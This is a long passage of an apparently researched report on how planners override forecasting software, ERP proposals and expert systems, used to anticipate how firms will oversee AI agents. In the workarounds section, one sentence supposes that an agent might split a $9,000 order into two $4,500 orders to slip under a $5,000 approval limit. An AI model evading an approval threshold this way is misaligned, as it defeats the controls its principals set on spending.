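The forecasts that the retailer's staff left alone had a median error of 13.5%, while repeating the previous week's sales would have given 12.7%, so the staff were evidently not leaving them alone because the software had done especially well. A proper test has to follow the same people using the same system, and one anecdote comes closer to that. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early, then accept the rest once they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

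The retailer's increases doubled the mean error, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. These figures are misleading about accuracy because the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than expected sales. For example, they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 because a stock of 550 would rarely run out. If the store then sold 500, the log would show a 10% error, even though holding 550 may have been sensible.

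The forecasters called these figures "forecasts" too, so other managers could easily read them as expected demand. If the ordering software then added its own safety stock, the firm would pay for the safety margin twice. The retailer also hadn't decided what risk of running out was acceptable, so nobody can use the log to judge whether its forecasters set stock levels well.

Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) found the same confusion in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the firm had a demanding target for keeping products in stock. The target should affect how much a firm orders, but it doesn't affect how much customers want. A company that trained an AI agent on a log of such forecasts could teach it to treat a safety margin as demand.

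### One drug company in 37 countries

Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee studied a larger set of overrides at the Dutch drug company Organon. Its headquarters sent statistical forecasts to one or two experts in each country, who could change them freely. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) covered 37 countries and forecasts from one to twelve months ahead. On average, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the model's at every horizon. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) similarly found that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse.

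In about half of the combinations of country and product category, the experts' changes contained information that helped explain later sales. But the experts gave that information too much weight, as the British planners did with good news, and accuracy improved when the researchers scaled the changes down.

The six-month-ahead forecast mattered most to Organon's supply chain, and part of the experts' bonus depended on it. The experts overweighted their own contribution most at that horizon. On one of the two error measures, the typical loss of accuracy was also worst at around six months. The bonus may have led the experts to intervene more without improving the forecasts.

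Habit also seems to have played a part. *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) reports that experts' changes were largely predictable. In predicting a change, the expert's previous adjustment had about three times as much weight as the model's past errors.

Organon's experts may have had less to correct than the British manufacturers' planners, which could explain why they did worse. Organon used a variant of ForecastPro, a commercial forecasting package, while the British firms used untuned software. Another possible reason is that some experts weren't adjusting the model's forecast at all. About half of those in an earlier survey said they ignored it when making their own. The log would still record any difference between the two forecasts as an override.

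### Six studies together

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them all the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was again more likely to do harm, while lowering one typically helped, particularly when the cut was large.

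The average is a poor guide to what any one firm should expect. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, the 2023 preprint of this analysis reported improvements in forecast value added of 16.5% to 84.4%, depending on the dataset. A firm needs its own log to learn whether its planners help.

More important for AI agents, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the system lacked. Such use is the main reason for letting them override the system. As Doherty reports from the preprint, the strongest influences on their changes were the current system forecast, the last error and the last adjustment, all of which forecasting software typically displays. If so, planners may keep reworking forecasts even after an agent has access to everything they know.

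None of the six datasets recorded why anyone changed a forecast, so the researchers had to infer reasons from patterns. A planner who raised a forecast in March because a competitor had left the market would have good reason to raise it again in April. This would look just like habit in the log. The pooled result makes it less likely that most overrides rest on private information, but it can't show how many do.

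### Logs from machine-learning systems

Most of these logs come from fairly simple statistical software, but *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied a machine-learning system at a large European retailer. It covered 30 million forecasts for 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners changed about 5% of them, or roughly 1.5 million, and half of the changes improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university of two of the researchers.

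A 50% success rate is a little better than random changes would achieve, given the risk of overshooting, but on average the planners added nothing to accuracy. They often corrected for weather or discounts the system had already included. They also made many large increases, sometimes doubling the forecast, and these were often wrong. When planners had information the system lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's move, the chance of an improvement rose to more than 70%.

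Planners at this retailer left 95% of forecasts unchanged, so they were in effect practising exception handling, but they chose the exceptions themselves. They paid more attention to expensive products, which makes economic sense, but they couldn't tell from a product's value whether its forecast was wrong.

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, followed a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional model with an AI system. They combined about 575,000 observations from the retailer with two laboratory experiments. People made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, so they do at least some rework in response to quality rather than out of habit. They also reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from an AI system, a pattern related to algorithm aversion. A firm that installs an agent could therefore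 see many overrides after early mistakes and fewer later, and a survey taken in the early period would overstate how much rework will last.

There is less evidence on planning with little human involvement. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared automated and human-adjusted machine-learning forecasts in a retail field experiment. People helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and were least likely to help with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which draws on data from another large retailer, seems to conflict with this on uncertainty. Managers there improved forecasts when conditions were uncertain or the system had little history to work from, and made them worse when under pressure from stakeholders. The term "uncertainty" may mean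 different things in the two studies, so uncertainty alone is not yet a sound basis for deciding which forecasts to refer to people.

Researchers have also begun to use AI to make the adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that makes the revisions planners usually make, choosing from a limited set of actions and citing evidence for each. This would at least supply the reasons missing from the older logs, but it doesn't guarantee better adjustments. *JudgeCast* (2026), a system that makes judgement-based adjustments to a base forecast, sometimes moved the forecast in the wrong direction or changed one that was already close.

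### What a log leaves out

Firms rarely keep good records of why planners change forecasts. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for each adjustment. None of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively. Three of the four companies' systems had a place for notes, but the forecasters couldn't use their notes to explain their adjustments. The records can therefore look the same whether a planner was acting on real news, protecting a bonus or trying to look busy.

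Doherty, who works for the supply-chain software company Lokad, goes further and argues that logs can't show whether a change reflected insight or luck. He is right about any single change, because sales may rise for reasons unrelated to the planner's. But it is hard to attribute thousands of changes to luck when 79% of the larger cuts went in the right direction. Lokad also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells an alternative to this kind of forecasting.

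Override logs also don't record the time people spend reviewing forecasts, including those they leave unchanged, so *Phorecaster365* recommends measuring review time in any trial. A smaller error doesn't necessarily mean more profit, since a better forecast for a cheap product with plenty of stock may save almost nothing. Applying the review-cost rule requires both the cost of checking and the loss from an error, and override logs usually contain neither. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) instead used a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops to test whether letting merchants override forecasts raises profits.

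For one product in one month, the system's original forecast in the log is a reasonable guide to what would have happened without adjustments. It is a much less reliable guide to what would happen under a permanent ban on them. The planners' figures affect how much the firm makes and sells, and those sales become the data for the system's next forecast. A ban would also change how people behave. Managers might tune software whose forecasts planners had been correcting for years, or an account manager who could no longer raise a forecast might phone the factory and ask for extra stock. To measure the effects of a ban, a firm would have to remove the right to adjust forecasts for a random selection of products and compare the results with those for the remaining products.

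## Case studies of forecasting software and ERP inside companies

Override logs seldom record why planners change forecasts, so researchers have to watch planners at work and question them. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, did this at the British subsidiary of a US drug company. It was one of the four companies whose logs they had analysed with colleagues in 2009. In 2004 they and other researchers visited for about six months, watched two forecasting meetings, interviewed seven staff and spoke to two of the software vendor's developers. They returned fourteen years later to see what had changed.

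### Eighteen years with one forecasting package

The subsidiary bought its forecasting package in about 1997 and used it until 2015. Before the purchase, staff had often forecast by laying a ruler across a paper graph of past sales. A group of middle managers chose the package by nine votes to one over two alternatives, one of them an ERP system. Their main reason was that it was easy to use, although vendors sell such packages largely on the accuracy of their statistics. Marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts.

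Three logistics managers produced the baseline forecasts for around 350 products, two months ahead. The software was supposed to extend the past pattern of sales, and the result would then be adjusted at a meeting for market intelligence, such as the outcome of a tender or a competitor's plans.

The forecasters also reworked the baseline. The software could only project straight-line trends, but the forecasters believed that a drug's sales rise slowly as doctors start to prescribe it, level off, and fall once the patent expires. They therefore changed how much sales history the software used, usually two years but sometimes as little as six months, until the trend looked right. If it still looked wrong, they dragged the line with the mouse. One forecaster admitted not knowing how the system calculated its figures. The manual had long been missing, and nobody had training in statistical forecasting.

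The curve in sales is a weak reason for all this intervention. Suppose a drug sells 1,000 packs a month and its monthly growth slows from 20 packs to 19 and then 18. A straight-line forecast that assumes growth stays at 20 would be only three packs too high after two months. A patent expiry would cause a much larger error, but that happens once in a product's life. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that the straight lines gave people a pretext for intervening.

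The forecasts then went to 17 product-group meetings a month, which together took about 80 person-hours. Each included a product manager, a forecaster and staff from market research, finance and the commercial side, so a typical meeting probably lasted about an hour. At the meeting on animal medicines, nobody challenged the product manager's figures. At the one on a human medicine, the group examined the last three months of sales and looked for a cause for every change. Someone explained high November sales by saying "We always do better in November", then remembered that they hadn't done better the previous November.

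The company had kept no record of the software's original forecasts, so the researchers simulated them with Forecast Pro, which has a similar algorithm, for the 136 products that had enough data. Redrawing the baselines by hand barely improved accuracy. The median error was 14.5% for the forecasters' baselines and 14.8% for the simulated automatic ones. The company's own software may have done better than 14.8%, because the simulation had only 24 months of history.

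The meetings achieved more: they changed 62.3% of the baselines, and the median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%. (The starting figure is higher than 14.5% presumably because this comparison covers only the forecasts that the meetings changed.) Only 51.3% of forecasts improved, but the median error still fell because the more successful changes tended to be larger. As at the other manufacturers, lowering a forecast helped more reliably than raising it.

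These figures are less damning than the study's title suggests. Eighty hours a month is about half a full-time job, and a drug company could plausibly recover that cost if a three-point fall in error reduced surplus stock or shortages. The redrawing of baselines is much harder to defend. But nobody at the company could have made either calculation, because it had no baselines for comparison and only rudimentary measures of error.

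The subsidiary relied on the software every month but usually changed its output. Managers called the final figures "System forecasts", although people had revised many of them twice. One logistics manager described the software as "fairly extensively used".

### Who gained from easy overrides

The vendor made money by selling one standard package to many customers. A developer told the researchers that the firm couldn't add a feature for a customer unless the customer helped pay for it. Easy overrides let each customer's own staff adapt the forecasts. They also protected the vendor from blame, since it is hard to fault the software for a forecast that a person has changed. Satisfied users kept paying for maintenance and upgrades and helped attract new customers.

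The forecasters had to present their baseline forecasts to colleagues who expected a reason for every rise and fall. A forecast that closely followed the last few months looked more credible than one that treated most of the movement as noise. Product managers gained status by showing how well they knew their markets, and they could push a forecast in a direction that suited them. One manager called the system useful but said "no way can it have the market intelligence".

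Senior managers wanted every department to agree on a single forecast, and the software let a group view and change a graph together on a large screen. It also looked modern and cost little compared with the company's turnover. As far as the managers could tell, they were getting good forecasts from an advanced system.

People could do all this in good faith. Sometimes a manager knew about an event that the software couldn't foresee. Fildes and Goodwin argue that the software's failures on those occasions also made people distrust it in ordinary months, when its errors were only noise. They treat this as an example of algorithm aversion. A marketing manager with a reputation as an expert also found it hard to say that a change in sales had no known cause.

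The managers were sceptical when one of the researchers suggested a model built around product life cycles, even though it would have addressed their complaint about straight lines. Their scepticism is the best evidence that the complaint was partly a pretext, although they may also have doubted that an outsider's idea was worth the disruption.

A weakness of this kind of explanation is that the researchers inferred each group's interests from interviews and observation after seeing that the arrangement lasted, and almost any lasting arrangement can be made to look as if it served everyone. A better test is what happened when somebody removed part of the arrangement.

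### How the company replaced it

In 2013 the wider organisation adopted SAP's planning product, APO, for every region, for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Managers outside Britain thought it inefficient for each region to forecast in its own way, some of them using Microsoft Excel, and in 2011 the parent company had set up a small central team for demand forecasting. The organisation had also started using SAP's software. Nobody compared the accuracy of different algorithms before choosing APO, and Fildes and Goodwin cite an assessment that its forecasting methods were limited.

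The new system stopped users from altering the algorithm's settings but still let them change its forecasts. A manager who led the change estimated that forecasts for established products were 70% statistics and 30% judgement, and that the split for new products was even. He believed that the mean error had fallen by about seven percentage points, but had no data to support this.

The British staff reportedly put up little resistance to losing the freedom to redraw baselines, which suggests it mattered less to them than the analysis of interests implies. One forecaster complained that the new graphs were less flexible and the system was harder to use at first. Otherwise, managers reported curiosity and interest, and central staff won trust by meeting with local teams to agree on the final forecast. Most of this account comes from people who ran the change, so it may understate the resistance.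 Still, the subsidiary stopped redrawing baselines when headquarters insisted, though it kept the other kind of override.

A company's choice of platform could similarly change how it reviews AI agents. If headquarters standardises on one vendor's agents and one set of permissions, that decision could add or remove thousands of approval steps before anyone has measured whether they prevent errors.

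### The same software with new procedures

*Forecast quality improvement with Action Research* (Phillips and Nikolopoulos, 2019) describes nearly the opposite case, in which the software stayed and the procedures around it changed. In action research, the researcher helps to change an organisation while studying it. Christina Phillips spent three years at a manufacturer of a complex biological product, which the paper calls PharmaCo. She studied the company for two days a week and worked there as a business analyst for one. The company made clear that she was not to touch the forecasting system.

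Phillips found that demand was fairly constant when she added it up over three months, the usual lead time, but the production schedule kept changing because people were reacting to noise. Planners started with small changes, such as separating export sales from European sales and tracking how many days they had left to sell each product. They also stopped rounding forecast quantities up to larger batches, which had made the schedule chaotic. Drawing on the research about overrides, they made fewer upward adjustments but kept making downward ones.

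By spring 2016, the company was turning over its stock 40% faster and had about 30% fewer planning staff, with production volumes unchanged. Workshops that year uncovered a larger problem. Everyone had up-to-date information about stock, and their reactions to it were causing much of the disruption. A daily report listed the products at risk of running short, and planners, testers and quality staff rearranged their work in response. Some gamed the system to favour particular items.

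The company stopped using the report and froze the schedule 14 weeks ahead, so planners could change it only as a group. The total workforce then fell by another 7%, which a senior manager attributed partly to the project.

Phillips also proposed control charts in 2014 to show planners when sales were unusual enough to need attention. The planners rejected them because they already knew their customers and checked alerts daily. By late 2016, one planner was asking for control limits. The planners who would have to rely on exception handling took more than two years to accept it, even with a researcher on site every week.

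The savings are hard to attribute because there was no similar factory to compare with, and because Phillips helped design the changes she then evaluated.

Neither company was chosen at random. The British subsidiary invited researchers in partly because it wanted better forecasts, and the PharmaCo paper's subtitle calls the case a "success story". Companies whose forecasting works well have less reason to let researchers in, and failed projects are less likely to reach a journal. The two cases therefore can't establish how common either outcome is, but they can disprove a general claim, such as that competition soon eliminates wasteful review. Wasteful review lasted for many years at the British subsidiary, a cost-conscious company that prided itself on modern management.

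Some findings from the British case probably apply more widely than others. Fildes and Goodwin saw similar behaviour in several companies, and Organon's records from 37 countries also contain frequent adjustments that did little good. The office politics may be less typical. At some other companies the researchers visited, sales staff showed little interest in forecasts, so product managers there would have had less reason to defend their own influence over the forecasts.

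### What ERP does without asking

ERP systems look like a clear success or a clear failure for automation, depending on which outputs one counts. In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) describe a system that responds to a single sales order by updating stock and creating an invoice, and may also change the production plan, run a credit evaluation on the customer and generate purchase orders to suppliers. A person starts the sequence, but nobody has to approve each step.

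ERP software acts autonomously on a very large scale. According to figures that Hitt and colleagues cite, more than 60% of multinational firms had implemented ERP by the late 1990s. Few people think of an invoice as a machine's decision, so this precedent is easy to overlook. The steps that ERP automates are simple to specify, and a planner would have nothing to add to them. Hitt and colleagues note, however, that a user's minor error in a tightly integrated system can quickly spread across the whole company.

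ERP's planning modules propose orders. Suppose a factory plans to fill 1,000 bottles of cleaner six weeks from now. It has 300 pump heads in stock and 200 on order, so the system calculates that it needs 500 more. If the supplier takes four weeks, the system proposes placing the order in two weeks. If the plan rises to 1,100 bottles, the proposed order rises to 600 pump heads. The planner can release the order, change it or leave it alone.

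Planners often do not act on such proposals. In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers (2008) compared a planning system's proposals with its planners' decisions. MRP, or material requirements planning, is the calculation in the pump-head example. They concluded that planners systematically neglected most of the system's recommendations, and did so more when the planning problem was more complex.

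The researchers chose a setting in which the system's model represented reality adequately, so planners couldn't justify ignoring it by saying the model was inadequate. A computer's ability to track many parts at once should also help most with complex problems. But a complex problem gives planners more chances to know something the model leaves out, and ignoring the system doesn't by itself prove that they decided badly. Proving that would require comparing the costs of the system's plan and the planners' plan, as Fildes and colleagues compared forecast errors.

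An ERP system processes most transactions on its own, but people frequently ignore its planning proposals. The same installation can therefore support a prediction that agents will act alone or a prediction that they will give advice people often ignore. An agent that posts invoices has a different precedent from one that plans production, even if both run on the same model.

### Spreadsheets and workarounds

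Many employees who disagree with an enterprise system find a way around it. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, defines a workaround as a deliberate adaptation that people make to get past an obstacle in their existing way of working, where the obstacle can be a technical fault, a rule or a manager's expectation. He collects examples from earlier studies:

- ERP users put credit-card payments into a field meant for a statistical code, because they thought the system lacked a proper place for them.
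- Call-centre staff selling insurance typed in dummy data, because the software required complete records before it would give a quote.
- In nursing homes, software blocked orders for excessive doses of medicine, so staff entered several smaller doses that added up to the full amount.

The nursing-home case suggests that any limit applied to one transaction at a time can be evaded. If a wholesaler lets an agent place orders below $5,000 without approval, a planner in a hurry might split a $9,000 order into two orders for $4,500, and so might an agent trying to complete its task. The dummy insurance data raise a different problem, because an agent that later reads those records can't easily tell which entries are false.

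Spreadsheets are the usual workaround for planning. Alter discusses "shadow systems", the private spreadsheets, databases and paper records that employees keep to make up for the limits of official software. A planner might copy the ERP system's proposed orders into a spreadsheet, reduce the one for a hotel chain, and type the new quantities back in. In manufacturing, van Assen's *Empirical studies in discrete parts manufacturing management* (2005) still examined spreadsheets and conventional planning boards alongside ERP. Neither work measures how much planning happens outside the official system.

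Shadow systems also distort adherence figures. If the ERP system stores only the quantity the planner finally entered, an override looks like an ordinary purchase order. Firms would have the same difficulty measuring how much people rework an agent's output if staff paste its draft into another program and edit it there. They would need to keep the agent's original output and compare it with what they eventually sent or bought.

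Workarounds may also start late. In *Understanding Behavioral Sources of Process Variation Following Enterprise System Deployment*, Bendoly and Cotteleer (2008) combined company case studies with controlled experiments and found that people who think a system fits their work badly can remain strongly intent on circumventing it, and that how easy this seems affects how soon they try. Compliance in the first months after a launch may therefore mean only that staff haven't yet found a way around the system. McKinley and colleagues' retail study suggests the opposite pattern, in which overrides could be most frequent early on and fall as the algorithm improves. Both can be true, because people have less to correct as a forecast improves, while a badly designed procedure remains just as annoying.

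Managers don't always object to workarounds. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014), based on case studies in two organisations, examines when managers may allow them because they could improve performance. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014) notes that researchers focused on compliance treat workarounds as failures of control, while those focused on redesigning processes treat them as a source of improvement. A workaround that many people use independently is often good evidence that the official procedure is missing something.

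### Did ERP make firms more productive?

Despite the ignored plans and the spreadsheets, firms that bought ERP performed somewhat better than firms that didn't. Hitt and colleagues obtained SAP's records of its US licence sales from 1986 to 1998 and matched them to the accounts of publicly traded companies. The full sample has 24,037 company-years, of which 4,069 belong to about 350 adopters. Their basic productivity estimate has this form:

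log(value added) = constant + *b* × ERP + *c* × log(capital) + *d* × log(labour) + controls for year and industry

Value added is sales minus materials. ERP equals 1 for adopters and 0 for other firms, so *b* is roughly the percentage by which adopters outproduce other firms with the same capital and labour. The estimate was 4.2% for value added, and 2.3% when the researchers used total output instead and counted materials as an input. In a smaller sample of large companies, where they controlled for the value of each company's computers, the estimates were 2.7% and 1.7%.

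Better-run firms may have been more likely to buy ERP, so comparing each adopter with its own past is more informative. Measured by value added, productivity rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% at completion, leaving it 1.1% lower than before. None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The data contain few observations after completion, and earlier survey work put the average wait for benefits at 31 months, so the study can't show whether productivity later recovered.

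Investors seem to have expected the new systems to benefit adopters. Adjusted for assets, adopters' market value was 7.9% higher at completion than before the project. The estimate controls for year, which removes the general rise in share prices during the 1990s but not any particular enthusiasm investors had for companies buying new technology.

The results also depended on what firms installed. The table compares adopters with non-adopters in the full sample.

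| SAP modules installed | Productivity (value added) | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| One module, or an unusual pair | +9.0% | +4.4% |
| Manufacturing, finance and information systems | −0.2% | +3.3% |
| The same plus project management | +3.6% | +6.9% |
| The same plus human resources | +8.2% | +9.2% |
| All five groups | +7.5% | +5.4% |

Firms with only the core SAP modules, which include the production planning that planners often ignore, were no more productive than firms without SAP. The paper suggests that the high figure for the human resources module may reflect investment in modern employment practices that came with it. The table casts doubt on the paper's headline estimate that adopters were worth about 13% more than other firms, since no group exceeds 9.2%.

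SAP supplied the licence data, and one of the three authors was his university's liaison with the company. The authors call reverse causality "a significant concern". The data show which modules a firm installed but not whether anyone followed the software's plans. A company could gain from faster invoicing and better records while its planners kept using spreadsheets, so the productivity results are not evidence that staff accepted ERP's advice.

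### Procedures as the source of authority

ERP was expensive mainly because firms had to fit the software and the organisation to each other. Hitt and colleagues cite figures of about $15 million and 21 months for a typical installation. Software licences made up 16% of a typical project's cost and consultants 60%. The chief executive of Allied Waste, which abandoned its SAP project, complained that SAP expects you to "change your business to go with the way the software works".

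Firms that did change their processes tended to fare better. *Strategic predictors of successful enterprise system deployment* (Ettlie, Perotti and colleagues, 2005) found that leadership and the redesign of business processes were among the factors that predicted how well adoption went at 60 large US companies that had recently adopted ERP. This is a correlation, and companies that can redesign their processes are probably good at other things too. But PharmaCo is further evidence, because its procedures changed while its forecasting software didn't.

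The way ERP gained control over transactions suggests why. Once the warehouse ships only orders that appear in the system, salespeople have to enter their orders there, whether or not they trust its figures. *Identity work in interdependent professional groups* (2024) observes that new enterprise systems often impose process changes and reduce the discretion of user groups. In production planning, by contrast, planners could usually work out quantities elsewhere and type them in.

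The quality of an agent's output alone is therefore a poor guide to how much authority the agent will get. Suppose the wholesaler adds an agent but keeps its weekly ordering meeting. The people in the meeting will still have reputations to maintain and numbers to discuss, so they will probably rework the agent's orders as they reworked the software's. If the wholesaler instead abolishes the meeting for routine products and has the agent send those orders directly to suppliers, overrides will fall even if the agent is no better than the old software.

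Rebuilding procedures around a system can also go wrong. Shang and Seddon, in *Managing process deficiencies with enterprise systems*, studied four firms in depth and checked their findings in seven more. They found that the deficiencies in firms' new processes arose mainly because the software was packaged and integrated. A package is built on its vendor's assumptions about how a business works, and changing one part of it can affect many others. AI agents might be easier to fit to a company's existing practices, since a manager can describe an exception in ordinary language instead of paying a consultant to configure it. That would make agents cheaper to install than ERP was, but it would also let companies skip the redesign and keep their old meetings and approvals.

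## What became of expert systems and automated credit decisions

Many expert systems worked as promised but went out of use anyway. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) took a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, traced an important subset by telephone and collected details on each. About a third were still thriving in 1992, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Assuming a steady rate, about 20% of the remaining systems disappeared each year.

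Gill's analysis suggests that expert systems fell out of use mainly because users didn't accept them, their developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because of technical or economic failures. Predictions that AI agents will act alone and predictions that they will advise people both assume that firms will keep them running. Most of the systems Gill studied didn't last long enough to settle into either role.

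The survival rate for all expert systems could have been higher or lower than a third, because a catalogue lists only what somebody chose to publicise. It includes both companies' best work and projects that were mostly hype, and it may omit some of the longest-lived systems. In *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, Hernandez (2001) reports that Richard Barfus, whose company MindBox sold expert systems, said satisfied customers kept quiet about theirs so that competitors wouldn't copy them. Barfus had a commercial reason to say this, but it is plausible. Published cases are also a poor guide to how common the systems were. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use, while *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of UK organisations, found very little use, much of it in routine roles.

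### What lasted at Nokia

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, looked back at eight systems they had helped develop at Nokia's research centre between 1986 and 1990. Three had gone out of use by about 1997. The other five survived in some form, although the researchers weren't sure that two were still running.

The parts that survived were often those that left people in control. One system for designing radio circuits was meant to apply experienced engineers' rules automatically. Updating the rules was too difficult and the automatic designs were too inflexible, but its graphical interface was still in use more than a decade later. A project-planning tool could schedule tasks by itself, but its users mostly moved them around by hand. CabCon, which designed cables, had only limited, mainly experimental use. Its automatic designs weren't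 good enough, and engineers found them awkward to improve. Easy overrides might have kept it in use, as they did the forecasting package at the British drug company.

Expert systems that fell out of use hadn't always failed. Engineers used another of the systems, DXCON, to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges, mostly by copying and modifying earlier configurations. Nokia stopped using it when fixed telephone exchanges became a less important business. Gill's category of shifting priorities may include similar cases, in which the company no longer needed the system.

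The Nokia sample is small. The researchers were judging their own work, and they chose these systems because the systems had been successful. The sample is better evidence of how automation shrinks in a surviving product than of how often expert systems survive.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital let customers choose the components of their computers, so most machines it sold were one of a kind. The VAX-11/780 alone had about 400 possible components in 1978. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program to configure orders. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how he and his colleagues succeeded with XCON, then called R1.

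| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Rules for special situations added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Program rewritten with less duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | New features and missing knowledge added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Extended to all US-built VAX-11 computers |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

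In autumn 1979, Digital tested the program on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the company's human configurers normally worked out.

Digital then used the program as an adviser. The technical editor who had configured these computers by hand became its "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before technicians used them to assemble the machines. After the test, people expected the program to soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But from May to December 1980, the supervisors filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

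XCON was doing better than that figure suggests. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, order-entry mistakes, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. Only the first three were faults in the system. If each report concerned one problem, about 24% of orders had an XCON error, roughly the rate in the test. Supervisors also raised false alarms on about 8% of orders. A firm that counted every complaint about an AI agent as the agent's error could overestimate the agent's error rate just as badly.

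About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON correctly added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980, a manager at one plant complained that this made XCON less useful. The plant's practice was to assemble whatever it could and ask the customer whether to buy the rest. The developers changed XCON so that it configured incomplete orders a second time without the additions.

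The first usable version of R1, an expert system at Digital, took less than one person-year to build. The group that Digital set up to maintain and extend it had 12 people. Polit, who worked at Digital, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that this group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie-Mellon before it could take over. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To avoid the same difficulty with later systems, Digital gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

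*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 Digital's expert system XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. Half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, so the maintainers had to revise about 60 a week. Digital developed a new programming language largely to make these revisions easier.

The expense seems to have been worthwhile. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCon had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and saved an estimated $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, from a teaching page, but even if the savings estimate is several times too high, the actual savings would still pay for a large maintenance group.

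Mistakes were also relatively easy to catch, because the plants assembled and tested the computers and would probably have found incompatible parts before delivery. Polit called XCON an integral part of manufacturing, but people can still check the output of a system they depend on. XCON is therefore stronger evidence of lasting use than of autonomy.

AT&T went further in connecting a similar program directly to its factories. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, which configured telephone equipment. For one product, hand-prepared specifications had taken 7 to 14 days to reach the factory, while PROSE could deliver a valid order "at the push of a button". It also checked customers' own configurations. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, but AT&T stored its product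 knowledge in a form that product specialists could understand with a little help, which reduced its dependence on a few trained programmers.

### Configuring orders in the sales office

Digital also built XSEL, which helped sales representatives choose components for a customer and then passed the order to XCON. In a summary of a book about the project, Powell calls it one of the first successful large expert systems and credits its users' involvement for that success.

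A very similar project ended badly at a company that published accounts call "CompuSys". McGraw-Hill Education's *CompuSys* reports that the manufacturing division had already succeeded with a system called Verifier. In the early 1980s it began work on Config, an expert system to help sales representatives produce error-free configurations before quoting a price. Verifier and Config resemble XCON and XSEL so closely that they could be the same projects under other names, in which case the two verdicts conflict. But the accounts don't name the real company, so it's safer to treat Config as a separate case.

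A group of representatives tried a prototype of Config between November 1981 and January 1982. They complained that it was slow, hard to use and unconnected to the system they used for price quotations. The engineers didn't link the two systems until 1985, and even then, representatives who used Config took longer to prepare quotations than those who didn't. In *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects*, Keil (2019) charts Config's share of quotations over 17 quarters on a scale that ends at 5%. He adds that representatives had no incentive to use it.

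Meanwhile, financial analyses valued the project at $43.9 million in 1982, $55.7 million in 1985 and at least $41.1 million in 1987. The system could have saved that much only if sales representatives used it. When surveys of the sales force were negative, the project's leaders asked for new surveys, sometimes of the same people. The company did not end the project until 1992, after one leader had died and the other had left.

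Config, an expert system for sales representatives at a computer company, had funding and committed developers for a decade, so lack of maintenance can't explain its failure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *If We Build It, They Will Come*, which discusses Config, argues that firms can improve one part of a process and make the whole worse. Config could have reduced configuration errors while taking time the representatives needed for selling. They could also prepare quotations without it, just as production planners could work out quantities outside an ERP system.

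### American Express

Config's developers had to persuade salespeople to open their program. American Express instead placed an expert system, the Authorizer's Assistant, between its main credit system and the staff who authorized charges. The main system already decided most requests from shops to approve a charge. It referred a small share, for example if the cardholder hadn't paid earlier bills or the charge was unusually large. The Authorizer's Assistant resolved some of these automatically and passed the others to a human authorizer with a recommendation (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson 1992, *The Credit Assistant*).

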